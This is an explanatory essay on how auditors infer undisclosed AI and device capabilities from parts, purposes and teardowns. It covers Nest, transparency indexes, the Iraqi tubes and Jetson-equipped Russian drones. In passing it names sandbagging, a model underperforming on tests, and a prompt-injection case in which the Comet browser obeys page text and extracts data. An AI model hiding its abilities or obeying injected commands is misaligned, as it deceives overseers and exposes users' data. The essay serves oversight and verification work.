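# Inferring undisclosed AI capabilities from known hardware, software and documented purposes

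## What counts as an undisclosed capability, and three ways to infer one

An undisclosed capability is something a system can do that its owner has not stated to the people who rely on the system or oversee it. Auditors, inspectors, researchers and journalists try to find such capabilities in AI systems by reasoning from what they can observe or look up, such as chips, code, buildings, electricity use, a service's answers and the owner's documented purposes. The same reasoning applies outside AI, and a household alarm is a simple example.

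In February 2019 Google used a software update to add its voice assistant to the Nest Guard, the combined alarm, keypad and motion sensor at the centre of its Nest Secure system, including devices customers already had at home. A voice assistant needs a microphone, but 9to5Google reported that when the Guard launched, its Google Store page listed motion, proximity and tamper detection and no microphone. Low (2019) wrote in Google's announcement of the update, *The Google Assistant is coming to Nest Secure*, that the Guard had one microphone and that it was off by default. According to the BBC's *Google admits error over hidden microphone*, the microphone was added to the product specification only that month, well over a year after Google had announced the Guard.

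The microphone is a component, an identifiable part of a system. In an AI system, a component may be a chip, a sensor, a cooling unit, a code library, a model or a connection to an outside tool. A documented purpose is the use that the maker or owner states in manuals, filings, contracts or product pages. The Guard's documented purpose was arming an alarm and detecting movement. Whether it had an undisclosed capability before the update depends on what "can do" means. According to Google, the Guard could not listen to anyone as installed. A file sent over the internet then made listening possible, and customers had no way of knowing that such a change could happen. The wider reading of "can do", which includes what a system could do after such a change, is more useful for oversight, provided that the person making the claim says which reading they mean.

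### Three forms of inference

When the new feature appeared, a Pocket-lint reporter presumed that the Guard must contain microphones nobody had known about. This is function-to-part inference, which concludes that a part exists because a known function requires it. It holds only if nothing else could supply the function. Pocket-lint also noted that owners could already control the alarm by voice through a separate Google Assistant device. Voice control of the alarm was therefore not evidence of a microphone in the Guard, but being able to speak to the Guard directly was. The inference also can't establish how many microphones there were. The reporter wrote of "microphones", and Google confirmed one.

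Part-to-function inference works in the opposite direction, from a known part to a function it makes possible. Someone who opened a Guard in 2018 and found the microphone could have concluded that, with suitable software, the device could pick up speech, but could not have told what Google wanted the microphone for. According to SlashGear's *Nest Secure had a mic Google told no one about for months*, Nest tweeted that it had included the microphone with features such as the Assistant in mind. Google later also mentioned possible security features, such as detecting breaking glass.

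Unexplained capacity is the hardware, energy or computing time left over after an investigator has counted all declared uses. A data centre could provide an example, though the Guard does not. Suppose a site draws enough electricity to run 10,000 chips and its owner declares work for 6,000. Either the other 4,000 are doing undeclared work, or the investigator has misjudged one of the two figures. Unlike a microphone, unexplained capacity gives no clue to what it is used for.

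### Present, implemented, enabled, used

People who say that a device "can listen" may mean that the necessary part is present, that the function is implemented in software, that someone has enabled it, or that someone has used it. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the Nest case has a different kind for each.

Google's admission confirmed that the Guard contained a microphone, which opening the device would also have shown. It did not establish whether any version of the software before February 2019 could read a signal from the microphone. The update is evidence that this capability was implemented from that month on. Even with the new software, the microphone stayed off until someone in the house, or someone with control of the account, turned it on. Low described an opt-in feature, with an email telling owners how to enable the microphone in the Nest app.

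The public had only Google's word on whether the microphone had been used. Google told reporters that it had never been on, and Android Authority's *Nest Secure has an unlisted, disabled microphone* (2019) also reported Google's claim that it had been inactive since the product's release. That may well be true, but neither the part nor the update shows whether it is. To check, an outsider would have needed other evidence, such as the earlier software or a record of what a Guard had sent over its owner's network. Even a record with no sign of microphone use would cover only the devices and months recorded.

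By contrast, proof that someone had used the microphone would also have shown that it was present, implemented and enabled. This is why investigators value traces of use, and why even a complete list of parts is a weak basis for an accusation.

### Models, chips and the services built on them

The parts of an AI system are harder to see than a microphone. A model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. What it computes depends on its parameters, a set of numbers that can run to hundreds of billions. Most of these are weights, which fix how strongly one value in the calculation affects the next, and people in the field commonly say "the weights" for the whole set. Training is the computing that adjusts the weights, over a great many examples, until the outputs improve. An inference workload is the computing that runs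 the finished model to answer requests, and it leaves the weights as they were. ("Inference" in this technical sense has nothing to do with drawing conclusions from evidence.)

Engineers measure both kinds of work in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications of numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) records that AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave a figure of 6 × 10²³ in 2024. Reaching such totals requires accelerator chips, which carry out many of these operations at the same time. Nvidia's H100, a common accelerator, peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format usually used for training. A thousand H100s running at that rate would reach AI21's total in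 6 × 10⁵ seconds, or about a week. In practice they would take longer, because training runs do not keep chips at their peak. The same chips can also run inference, so a hall full of accelerators is a known part with more than one possible function.

Most customers have no direct access to any of this. They use a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers. Someone who sees only inputs and outputs has black-box access; white-box access adds the weights, the code and the model's internal states. Between the customer and the model there is usually also a harness, software that manages the model's context, its tools and its repeated attempts at a task. With a harness and permission to browse, edit files or send messages, a model becomes an agent, a system that carries out tasks in several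 steps with little supervision. A developer who changes the harness can change what the system does without altering the weights, much as Google changed what the Guard did without altering its hardware.

The four claims also apply to software of this kind. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes HubSpot's Breeze Agents, which businesses use to build agents that work on their own records. By default these agents ask for approval before acting, but the business can change this setting, and agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. HubSpot has therefore implemented unsupervised action. Its documentation cannot establish whether a particular business has enabled it, or whether that business's agent has ever altered a customer's file unsupervised.

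### How much developers leave unstated

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a measure of how much AI developers leave outsiders to infer. It scores developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built, against 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they make public. In the 2025 edition, the latest, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies and found an average of 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average company met 17.8 of the 36 indicators on how people use a model and under what rules, 13.8 of the 30 on the model itself, and only 9.2 of the 34 on the data, labour and computing used to build it.

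| Topic | Average score | What most companies withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Data properties | 15% | size, languages and subject areas of the training data |
| Usage data | 25% | how much people use the model, where and for what |
| Compute | 26% | operations, chips, energy and water behind the training run |

Some of the gaps directly concern capability. Only IBM and Writer, a firm that sells models to businesses, disclose the compute used in their final training run. The developers whose models used the most compute, according to outside estimates, disclose the least about it. Six companies, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI, scored zero on basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. Twelve of the 13 publish results of capability tests, but none discloses how much its training data overlap with the tests, so readers cannot tell whether a model has a general ability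 or remembered the answers. Only seven list the capabilities they tried to improve in the last stages of training.

The average was 58 a year earlier, but the two scores are not directly comparable, because Wan and colleagues wrote 55 of the 100 indicators from scratch, kept nine unchanged and set a stricter standard for several of the rest. Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. The scores also reflect how much effort a company makes. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, and that the researchers compiled the information themselves for six companies that did not. The index covers the flagship models of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which have since been replaced, so it is better evidence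 of companies' disclosure habits than of what anyone knows about a current product.

Public information about agents is patchier. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information on each of 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025, and found nothing public for 227 of the 1,350 resulting fields (17%). The share was 56% (135 of 240) for fields on safety, evaluation and social impact. They found no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. Nine agents had published scores on capability benchmarks, often without a matching safety evaluation. According to the AI Agent Index website, four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy have a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. A test of the underlying model is a poor substitute, because planning, tools and memory affect what an agent does.

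An empty field means only that there could be an undisclosed capability, and we can't tell from either survey how often there is one. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" where they had found no public information and "None" only where they had confirmed absence. They read documents and tried demonstrations but did not test what the agents could do. They also left out systems that companies keep for internal use, which outsiders know even less about.

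### Concealment, omission and ignorance

An owner may leave a capability undisclosed because it wants to hide it, neglected to mention it, or does not know about it. In a statement carried by Malay Mail (2019), Google said the Nest microphone "was never intended to be a secret" and that leaving it out of the specifications was an error. Google's own announcement of the update mentioned the microphone, which supports that account. But Nest had included the microphone on purpose, with uses in mind, and had sold the device for more than a year while listing its other sensing functions on the product page. Fortune (2019) reported that the privacy group EPIC asked the US Federal Trade Commission for enforcement action aimed at making Google divest itself of Nest.

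The inference from voice control to a microphone is equally strong whether the owner forgot to mention the microphone or hid it. Intent does affect what an investigator should do next, because an owner who forgot will probably answer a direct question, while one who is hiding something may prepare for the inspection.

Outsiders trying to tell whether an AI developer is concealing something mostly have motives to go on. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about training data, and that companies may deliberately stay quiet about their computing infrastructure because they regard it as a competitive advantage. This is plausible, but a low score cannot confirm it. The scores do show that developers are not forced to stay silent, since IBM met every indicator on data and computing while Midjourney and Mistral met none. Active efforts to hide something are stronger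 evidence of concealment. Staufer and colleagues cite a finding about the AI search company Perplexity by Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. Perplexity publishes the names under which its programs visit web pages, but Cloudflare documented other, undeclared programs that used generic identifiers to get around websites' blocks. Because these programs were evading blocks, the failure to declare them cannot be explained as an oversight.

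Some capabilities go undisclosed because the owner does not know about them. Wan and colleagues allow for missing knowledge in their scoring. A company that lacks a figure, such as the energy use of a rented data centre, can still earn the point by saying so and naming who holds it. This is harder to do for capabilities, because developers do not write them into a model one by one. Training rewards better outputs, and it can produce abilities that no one planned alongside the ones the developer wanted. A full and honest list of what a company trained for would leave out these unplanned abilities. The company's own tests may miss them as well, either because nobody thought to look or because the model performs below its true ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

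Combining parts can also create undisclosed capabilities. In 2025 security researchers showed that Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, could treat text on a malicious web page as a command, and that a crafted link could make it extract data from connected services. Perplexity probably intended neither. Staufer and colleagues observe that the platform behind an agent builder such as HubSpot's cannot foresee every setting in which a customer will use an agent, and the customer cannot inspect the underlying model. The finished agent may be able to do things that neither company has disclosed, because neither has seen the whole system.

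## How strongly parts and purposes support a conclusion

A part is necessary for a function if nothing can perform the function without it. A set of parts is sufficient if the parts, connected and working, produce the function. The Nest Guard's microphone was necessary for its voice assistant but not sufficient. Listening needs a microphone, but having a microphone does not prove that a device listens. Assuming that it does is an easy mistake, which logicians call affirming the consequent.

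A missing part can also show that a device lacks a function, if the function requires that part. A device with no means of picking up sound cannot listen, whatever its software does. A missing part does not rule out a function that the device could provide in another way.

Whether a part counts as necessary depends on how the investigator describes it. A device that picks up speech needs something that turns sound into an electrical signal, but this doesn't have to be a component sold as a microphone, since a loudspeaker wired as an input also works. The broader description is less likely to be wrong but also less informative. To name a particular chip or model, an investigator has to rule out every substitute.

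### Requirement trees

A requirement tree sets out what a function needs and where there is more than one way to provide it. The investigator starts from the function, asks what must be in place for it to work, and then asks the same of each answer, noting whether the items are all needed or are alternatives. For a device that obeys spoken commands, the tree looks like this:

- The device obeys a spoken command (needs all three)
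  - something that turns sound into an electrical signal
  - a program that turns the signal into a command (needs one of two)
    - on the device: a stored speech model, with enough memory and processing power to run it
    - on a server: a network connection, software that sends the recording, and a speech model at the other end
  - a link from the command to whatever carries it out

This tree has two complete paths, and only the parts that appear in both are necessary. Someone who watches the device obey can therefore conclude that it picks up sound and that commands reach the thing they control, but not that it contains a speech model or that it sends recordings out of the house, which is probably what the owner wants to know.

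The investigator can test whether the device or a server recognises speech by cutting every network connection, including any built-in mobile link. If the device still carries out spoken commands, it must be recognising speech itself. If it stops, a server is probably doing the recognition, although some products won't run offline for unrelated reasons, such as a failed licence check. The test has to use full commands because many voice assistants detect the wake word on the device and send what follows to a server.

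Leaving an alternative out of a tree can make a part look necessary when it isn't. Suppose a chatbot quotes this morning's headlines. That suggests a web search tool, but the harness might be adding a news feed to every request, or the user might have pasted the headlines in. An investigator who considered only search would report a tool that may not exist.

### The IAEA's physical model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not use civil nuclear programmes to make weapons, keeps a reference work of this kind for the entire nuclear industry. Its Physical Model, first drafted in the late 1990s, covers the ways a state could obtain weapons material. Each major step of the nuclear fuel cycle has its own volume, according to *Updating the Physical Model for Open Source Analysis* (Feldman and Reed, 2017). The volume on enrichment, which raises the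 proportion of the uranium isotope used in weapons, has separate entries for gas centrifuges, gaseous diffusion and other processes, of which a state needs only one.

For each process, the model lists indicators: equipment, materials, techniques, by-products and other traces in the environment. Agency staff and consultants grade each indicator strong, medium or weak. *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value* (Reed and Feldman, 2021) explains that the grade measures how specific an indicator is to one step. An item found almost only in that step is strong, and one with many other uses is weak.

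The grades do not measure how necessary an item is. Reed and Feldman, who work at US national laboratories and were writing largely outside the agency's revision process, proposed a separate rating for this. In their example, a state can make the rotor of a gas centrifuge, its fast-spinning tube, from maraging steel (a very strong alloy) or carbon fibre, so neither material is necessary. They also proposed a rating for general nuclear relevance. Uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, appears in several steps and so does little to identify any one of them, but an inspector who found it would always want to know why it was there.

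Specificity determines how much an investigator learns from finding an item, and necessity determines how much they learn from not finding it. An undeclared stock of carbon fibre might be a useful lead, but its absence would not clear a state, which could be using steel instead. Training a very large model without AI accelerators is impractical, so their absence would be informative, but they have so many other uses that their presence proves little.

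### Weighing clues with Bayes' rule

Most clues are neither proof nor worthless, and Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh them. In its odds form the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The prior odds are the odds before considering a clue, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the clue if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

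Suppose a firm has declared that it uses a data centre only for inference, but an investigator suspects that it also trains models there. Suppose also that one in ten comparable sites does undeclared training, which is 100 sites out of 1,000. The firm then advertises for an engineer to oversee long training runs. If 40% of the training sites would place such an advertisement and 10% of the others would, perhaps for work elsewhere, the likelihood ratio is 4. The advertisement would then appear at 40 training sites and 90 others, so the probability that the firm trains models at this site is about 31%.

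Next, a trade journalist reports that the firm trains models at the site. If such a report would appear for 30% of the remaining training sites and 10% of the others, the ratio is 3. That leaves twelve training sites and nine others, so the probability rises to about 57%. But if the journalist was only repeating the advertisement, the report was equally likely whether or not the firm trains there, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 31%.

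The ratio for each new clue therefore has to take account of the clues already counted. Partly dependent clues fall in between. If the journalist had also spoken to someone who vaguely remembered the site, the ratio might be 1.5 and the result 40%. *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues' study of how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements, recommends combining imperfect tools in ways that address their individual weaknesses. Two estimates made from the same satellite image would not do this, because an error in the image would affect both.

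The result also depends heavily on the prior. With ratios of 4 and 3, a prior of 1% rises only to 11%, while a prior of 50% rises to 92%, so two investigators who agree about every clue can still reach different conclusions about the firm. The ratios are usually judgements too, and their errors compound when the ratios are multiplied, so an audit that presented 57% as a measurement would be misleading.

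The rule is still useful because it makes investigators ask how likely the clue would be if their suspicion were wrong. If a function is impossible without a certain part, that likelihood is zero, and seeing the function proves the part is present. If innocent owners have a part as often as guilty ones, the ratio is 1 and the part is no evidence of guilt. Owners would document an innocent purpose whether or not they had something to hide, so the statement alone has a ratio near 1. It is stronger evidence if the owner made it before anyone was suspicious, or if it includes details that outsiders can check.

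### When failing to find a part is evidence

A failed search is evidence that a part is absent only to the extent that the search would have found it. Let *d* be the chance of finding the part if it is there, and assume that the search never reports a part that isn't. A failed search then multiplies the odds that the part is present by 1 − *d*. Starting from even odds, a failed search with *d* = 90% lowers the probability that the part is present to about 9%, while one with *d* = 10% lowers it only to about 47%.

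Investigators often have to guess at *d*, though they can calculate it if they choose the items to inspect at random. It depends partly on where they look. Reed and Feldman note that a filament-winding machine, which makes centrifuge components, would not be on the operating floor of an enrichment plant, so an inspector who doesn't see one there learns nothing about whether the state owns one.

An owner who is good at hiding things lowers *d*, which makes a failed search less informative. Even perfect concealment only raises the multiplier to 1, so a failed search is never in itself evidence that the part is there.

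### The Iraqi aluminium tubes

Between 2001 and 2003, US intelligence agencies and the IAEA disagreed about why Iraq was trying to buy aluminium tubes, and the Bush administration used one of the explanations to argue for war. According to *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright, 2003), Iraq's military procurement organisation set out in 2000 to buy 60,000 tubes made of 7075-T6, a very strong aluminium alloy. The tubes were to be 900 mm long and 81 mm across, with 3.3 mm walls and an anodised coating against corrosion. A Chinese factory shipped about 2,000 in May 2001, and Jordan seized the container. Albright was a party to the argument, having publicly disputed the CIA's account before the war, but the official inquiries later agreed with him about what the tubes were for.

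The CIA concluded that the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges, which would mean that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. Centrifuge rotors need strong material, several early designs used aluminium, and an order for tens of thousands suggested a production plant. *Case Study: Iraq*, the WMD Commission's (2005) review of the intelligence for the US president, also records the CIA's reasonable reply to the objection that aluminium rotors were outdated, which was that Iraq had built no other kind without extensive foreign help. The Defense Intelligence Agency agreed with the CIA. The army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, in effect agreed too by judging the tubes a poor choice for rockets.

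The Department of Energy, which had the government's main expertise on centrifuges, thought the tubes were for rockets, as did the State Department's intelligence bureau and the IAEA. In the 1980s Iraq had bought 160,000 tubes to make the motor bodies of an 81 mm rocket copied from an Italian model, the Medusa. IAEA inspectors had seen thousands of them in the 1990s, and Iraq had declared their use in 1996, years before it ordered the new tubes. Albright's figures show how closely the new tubes matched the old ones, and how much they differed from an early Zippe-type centrifuge rotor of similar diameter.

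| | Tubes sought, 2000–2002 | Tubes bought for rockets, 1980s | Zippe-type rotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 900 mm | 900 mm | under 400 mm |
| Outer diameter | 81 mm | 81 mm | 76 mm |
| Wall thickness | 3.3 mm | 3.3 mm | 1 mm |
| Material | 7075-T6 aluminium | 7075-T6 aluminium | aluminium alloy |
| Coating | anodised | none | none |

The coating is the only mismatch with the rocket tubes, and corrosion can explain it. Iraq had stored its earlier, uncoated tubes outdoors, where they corroded so badly that it salvaged fewer than 20,000 of them. A centrifuge rotor needs no coating. To make rotors from the new tubes, Iraq would have had to cut them to less than half their length and shave off most of the wall. According to the commission, it would then have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of these inefficient centrifuges to produce enough material for one weapon a year. The carbon-fibre design that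 Iraq had built before 1991 had four to five times the capacity.

The CIA's other arguments were weaker than they looked. It regarded the tight manufacturing tolerances as excessive for a rocket, but they were looser than those Iraq had previously specified for centrifuges, and would have served little purpose on a wall that was going to be machined away. The Iraqi engineer who set them told IAEA inspectors that he wanted to improve accuracy and stop rockets sticking in their launchers. The agencies' joint assessment treated a price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign of high priority, but a US manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 without the tight tolerances. Iraq's secrecy was consistent with both explanations, because Albright points out that UN resolutions barred Iraq from importing the tubes in this way for any purpose.

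The CIA estimated that making two weapons a year would take 25,000 centrifuges. By Albright's count, a plant that size would also need 50,000 bearings, 25,000 casings and 50,000 end caps, but nobody detected Iraq buying them. Iraq's agents had faxed the tube specifications to foreign companies and advertised on aluminium industry websites, so other purchases on this scale would probably have come to light. The lack of detected purchases was therefore evidence against the centrifuge theory, though weaker than if Iraq had been buying everything openly.

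In September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the president's national security adviser, told CNN that the tubes were "really only suited for nuclear weapons programs". No agency's analysis supported a claim that strong, and even the CIA accepted that the tubes could be for rockets. The agencies' joint assessment, the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, recorded the majority view that Iraq's pursuit of the tubes was "compelling evidence" of a revived nuclear programme. The Department of Energy and the State Department dissented on the tubes.

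But in March 2003, shortly before the invasion, the IAEA told the UN Security Council that it had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that rockets best explained the order and that Iraq's centrifuge work had essentially ended in 1991. It did find that Iraq's rocket makers had previously used tubes that fell short of the new specifications and, just before the war, were accepting poorer ones made in Iraq. The group attributed these inconsistencies largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors. According to *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr 2004), the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the information available before the war had already pointed to rockets. The WMD Commission agreed and called the error a failure of analysis.

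### Which rule the analysts broke

The basic error was to treat a possible use as the intended use. Every agency accepted that Iraq could make centrifuges from the tubes, and the commission found that this agreement led many analysts to regard the tubes as evidence that Iraq was doing so. But a part with other uses can show only that a use is possible. To go further, the analysts needed to compare how likely Iraq was to order these particular tubes for centrifuges with how likely it was to order them for rockets. Tubes ordered for rockets would probably match the existing rocket in length, diameter, wall thickness and alloy, while tubes ordered for centrifuges would match it only by coincidence or as a disguise.

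The CIA neglected the rocket side of this comparison. In early September 2002 it turned down an officer's suggestion to get the Medusa's specifications, on the grounds that it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. The Ground Intelligence Center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket. Albright describes a table in a January 2003 CIA briefing to the IAEA that compared the tubes with two old centrifuge designs but left out the rocket, which matched the tubes on every dimension.

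Iraq could have been disguising the tubes' purpose, but the analysts reasoned badly about that possibility. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story and took it as further support for its view. But if a denial makes a claim more likely, a confession would have to make it less likely, which is absurd here. Iraq's reputation for deception was at most a reason to give its denial little weight, not to discount the 1996 declaration or the tubes that inspectors had seen.

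The analysts also counted the same evidence more than once. They suspected that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, which was reasonable given what it had hidden before 1991. That suspicion led them to read the tubes as centrifuge parts, and they then cited the tubes as proof of the programme. The Ground Intelligence Center's opinion made the CIA more confident, although that opinion rested on ignorance of the Iraqi rocket. Each agency had one vote in the joint assessment, and Albright reports complaints that agencies with no centrifuge expertise far outnumbered those that had it. The votes of agencies without that expertise added little independent evidence.

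The Department of Energy was right about the tubes but still concluded that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme. It based this on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, the regrouping of former nuclear staff, activity at suspect sites and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The department conceded that it had no evidence that the magnets were for nuclear use, and the documents behind the main uranium report were later found to be forged. Most of the other clues had innocent or non-nuclear explanations, so their likelihood ratios were close to 1, and multiplying several such ratios still gives a weak case. Of the agencies that contributed to the estimate, only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected both the claim that the tubes were for centrifuges and the conclusion that Iraq had restarted its programme.

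## Taking devices and chips apart

In a teardown, an investigator opens a device, identifies its parts and works out what they could do together. This is the most direct way to show that a part is present, and it would have revealed the Nest Guard's microphone. It is much harder to tell from the parts what a device actually does, or whether a person supervises it. The Russian weapons that Ukraine has recovered since 2025 illustrate both points.

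### From a marking to a data sheet

The investigator photographs the device before disturbing it, because the wiring shows which parts exchange data. The most important parts are the processor, which limits how fast the device can calculate; the memory, which limits how large a model it can hold; the sensors, which limit what it can detect; and the radios, which limit how it can communicate. The investigator can use the marking printed on most chips to find the maker's data sheet, which gives the chip's speed, capacity and connections. The investigator then checks whether the parts, wired as photographed, would be enough for the suspected function.

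In August 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, HUR, reported finding a small Nvidia computer in Russia's new S-71 Monokhrom cruise missile. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* reports that the chip was marked TE980M-A1 and sat on a module resembling a Jetson Orin NX, which Nvidia sells with 8 GB or 16 GB of memory for drones, robots and other battery-powered machines. Nvidia rates the Orin NX at up to 157 trillion AI operations a second. That peak assumes 8-bit numbers and a model with half its weights set to zero, so an ordinary model would run at no more than about half that rate. Other markings suggested that the chip was packaged in March 2025, and therefore that Russia finished the missile after that date.

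The missile also contained a Chinese camera module. Tom's Hardware suggests that the Jetson could recognise objects in the camera's images and help steer the missile in the last part of its flight. According to ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026), HUR said only that the component "may indicate" the use of AI.

The earlier steps can go wrong too. A module that resembles an Orin NX may be something else, counterfeiters relabel chips, and a manufacturer that wants to hide which chip it used can grind the markings off. Here the marking also did not show whether the module had 8 GB or 16 GB of memory, which affects what it could run.

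### What memory and bandwidth rule out

For a language model, the data sheet gives two upper limits. The first is on size, because the weights have to fit in memory:

memory for weights (bytes) = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The second is on speed. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token the processor has to fetch the weights from memory again, because they are far too large for the small stores inside the processor itself. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can fetch them, so for one user:

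maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, occupy 4 GB. The Jetson AGX Orin, the largest module in the Orin family, has a memory connection 256 bits wide that makes 6.4 billion transfers a second, for a bandwidth of 204.8 GB/s. Dividing by 4 GB gives a limit of about 51 tokens per second. The Orin NX has a connection half as wide, so its limit is about 26.

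| Bits per parameter | Weights of an 8-billion-parameter model | Limit at 204.8 GB/s (AGX Orin) | Limit at 102.4 GB/s (Orin NX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 GB | 12.8 tokens/s | 6.4 tokens/s |
| 8 | 8 GB | 25.6 tokens/s | 12.8 tokens/s |
| 4 | 4 GB | 51.2 tokens/s | 25.6 tokens/s |

Real devices fall short of these figures. The memory also has to hold the operating system and the model's running record of the conversation, and the processor reads that record along with the weights. The 8-bit version would therefore fit on the 16 GB Orin NX but not the 8 GB one. The memory size of the missile's module, which was not read, would matter to anyone asking which language models it could run.

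The speed limit depends on how many weights the processor reads for each token, and a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each one. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 30 billion weights that uses 3 billion per token needs 15 GB of memory, but the processor reads only 1.5 GB per token, which raises the AGX Orin's limit to about 137 tokens per second. Some software uses a small model to predict the next several tokens, which the large model then checks in a single reading of its weights. A server answering many people at once can share each reading among them, so its total output can far exceed the limit for one user.

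A device can also get around the memory limit by fetching weights from storage for every token, but this is much slower. With a drive that reads 2 GB a second, the 4 GB model would take at least two seconds per token.

An investigator can also use these limits to check an owner's account of a device by timing its output. Suppose a company says its device runs an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits on an Orin NX, but the device generates 60 tokens a second, which is faster than these limits allow. Either the model is smaller than stated, the software is reading fewer weights per token, or a server is generating the answers. Disconnecting the device from every network tests the last possibility.

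The limits exclude almost none of the models that a drone uses to find objects in video. YOLOv8 Nano, a popular object detector, has about 3 million parameters, or roughly 6 MB of weights at 16 bits. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that Scaleout Systems, a Swedish startup, ran this detector on a drone carrying a Jetson Orin Nano, one of the smallest modules in the Orin family. Scaleout claimed that the detector processed 30 images a second in flight. Any Orin module is therefore powerful enough to search video for vehicles.

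### The V2U drone

HUR published its teardown of the V2U, a Russian attack drone, on 9 June 2025. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense intelligence publishes data on new Russian strike UAV with AI* (2025), the drone's computer was a Chinese Leetop A203 built around a Jetson Orin. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* identifies the board as an A603, so an investigator relying on that article would consult a different data sheet. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* and SMG Conferences' *AI-enabled Russian loitering munition built on Nvidia, Sony, Intel components* describe other parts.

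| Part | What it makes possible | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin module | running AI models on board | which models, and what they learned to recognise |
| Sony IMX477 image sensor | images for navigation and targeting | whether software or a person interprets them |
| Lidar (laser distance sensor) facing down | measuring height, perhaps recognising terrain | which of the two it does |
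| One GPS module | satellite navigation where there is no jamming | how much the drone relies on it |
| 4G modem with a Ukrainian SIM card | live video and control over the mobile network | whether a pilot used it on a particular flight |
| Intel wireless adapter | Wi-Fi and Bluetooth | what it connects to |

HUR concluded from these parts that the V2U can search for and select targets autonomously, and stated this as fact. It was less certain about navigation, saying that the single GPS module "probably" meant Russia had given up on satellite navigation because of Ukrainian jamming, and that the drone "presumably" found its way by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. HUR's database entry, as quoted by SMG Conferences, is more cautious about targeting and lists "automatic targeting possible". The Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U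 autonomous loitering munition* (2025) called the drone a significant step for Russia, if the reports were true.

The listed parts don't show what the V2U had been trained to attack. Calibre Defence considers armoured vehicles and howitzers easy for software to recognise because little else looks like them. But soldiers near the front often travel in civilian cars, which a drone would struggle to tell from other cars. In May 2025, Serhii Flash, a Ukrainian who tracks Russian drones on Telegram, reported that seven V2Us had circled a village and then dived at cars and people in its marketplace. One had coloured markings on its wings, which he said let the drones recognise each other. This suggests the drones were coordinating, but pilots may have been watching through one or more of their cameras.

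The modem is better evidence than the Jetson of whether a person approves the strike. HUR said that a pilot could fly the V2U by live video over the mobile network. But *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) cites Ukrainian technical analysis that the drone lacks the communication parts needed for operator control, and concludes that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. The two descriptions cannot both be true of the same drone, though Russia may have built more than one version. HUR's list at least indicates that some V2Us had a link to an operator.

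Nobody can approve a drone's choice of target after launch if the drone has no working communications link. But investigators who find a modem in the wreckage cannot tell from that alone whether the operator confirmed every target, took over only when something went wrong, or lost the signal halfway.

A Jetson is weak evidence of whether a drone needs human approval to attack, because a drone that asks for approval must also recognise the target and so needs almost the same computer. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine-learning features still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. Kyiv Post reports HUR's view that operators guide the Lancet, one of Russia's most widely used attack drones, in real time, even as Russia tries to add Jetson-based targeting to it. Bondar cites an interview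 in which a Lancet operator described switching on an AI feature for the final approach, so the software takes control only after a person has begun the attack. In a Swedish demonstration in 2026, a drone found, ranked and attacked its target without needing communications, but a pilot stood by to take over.

A teardown can also miss AI that runs outside the device. Kronshtadt, the maker of Russia's Orion drone, advertised AI that assists the operator, but Ukrainian specialists who examined recovered Orions found none of the advanced onboard computing that such software usually needs. Bondar reasonably concludes that the Orion is a conventionally piloted aircraft with limited automation. But Kronshtadt had described much of this AI as part of the operator's workstation, which stays on the ground, so the wreckage, though good evidence about the aircraft, revealed almost nothing about the workstation.

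### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

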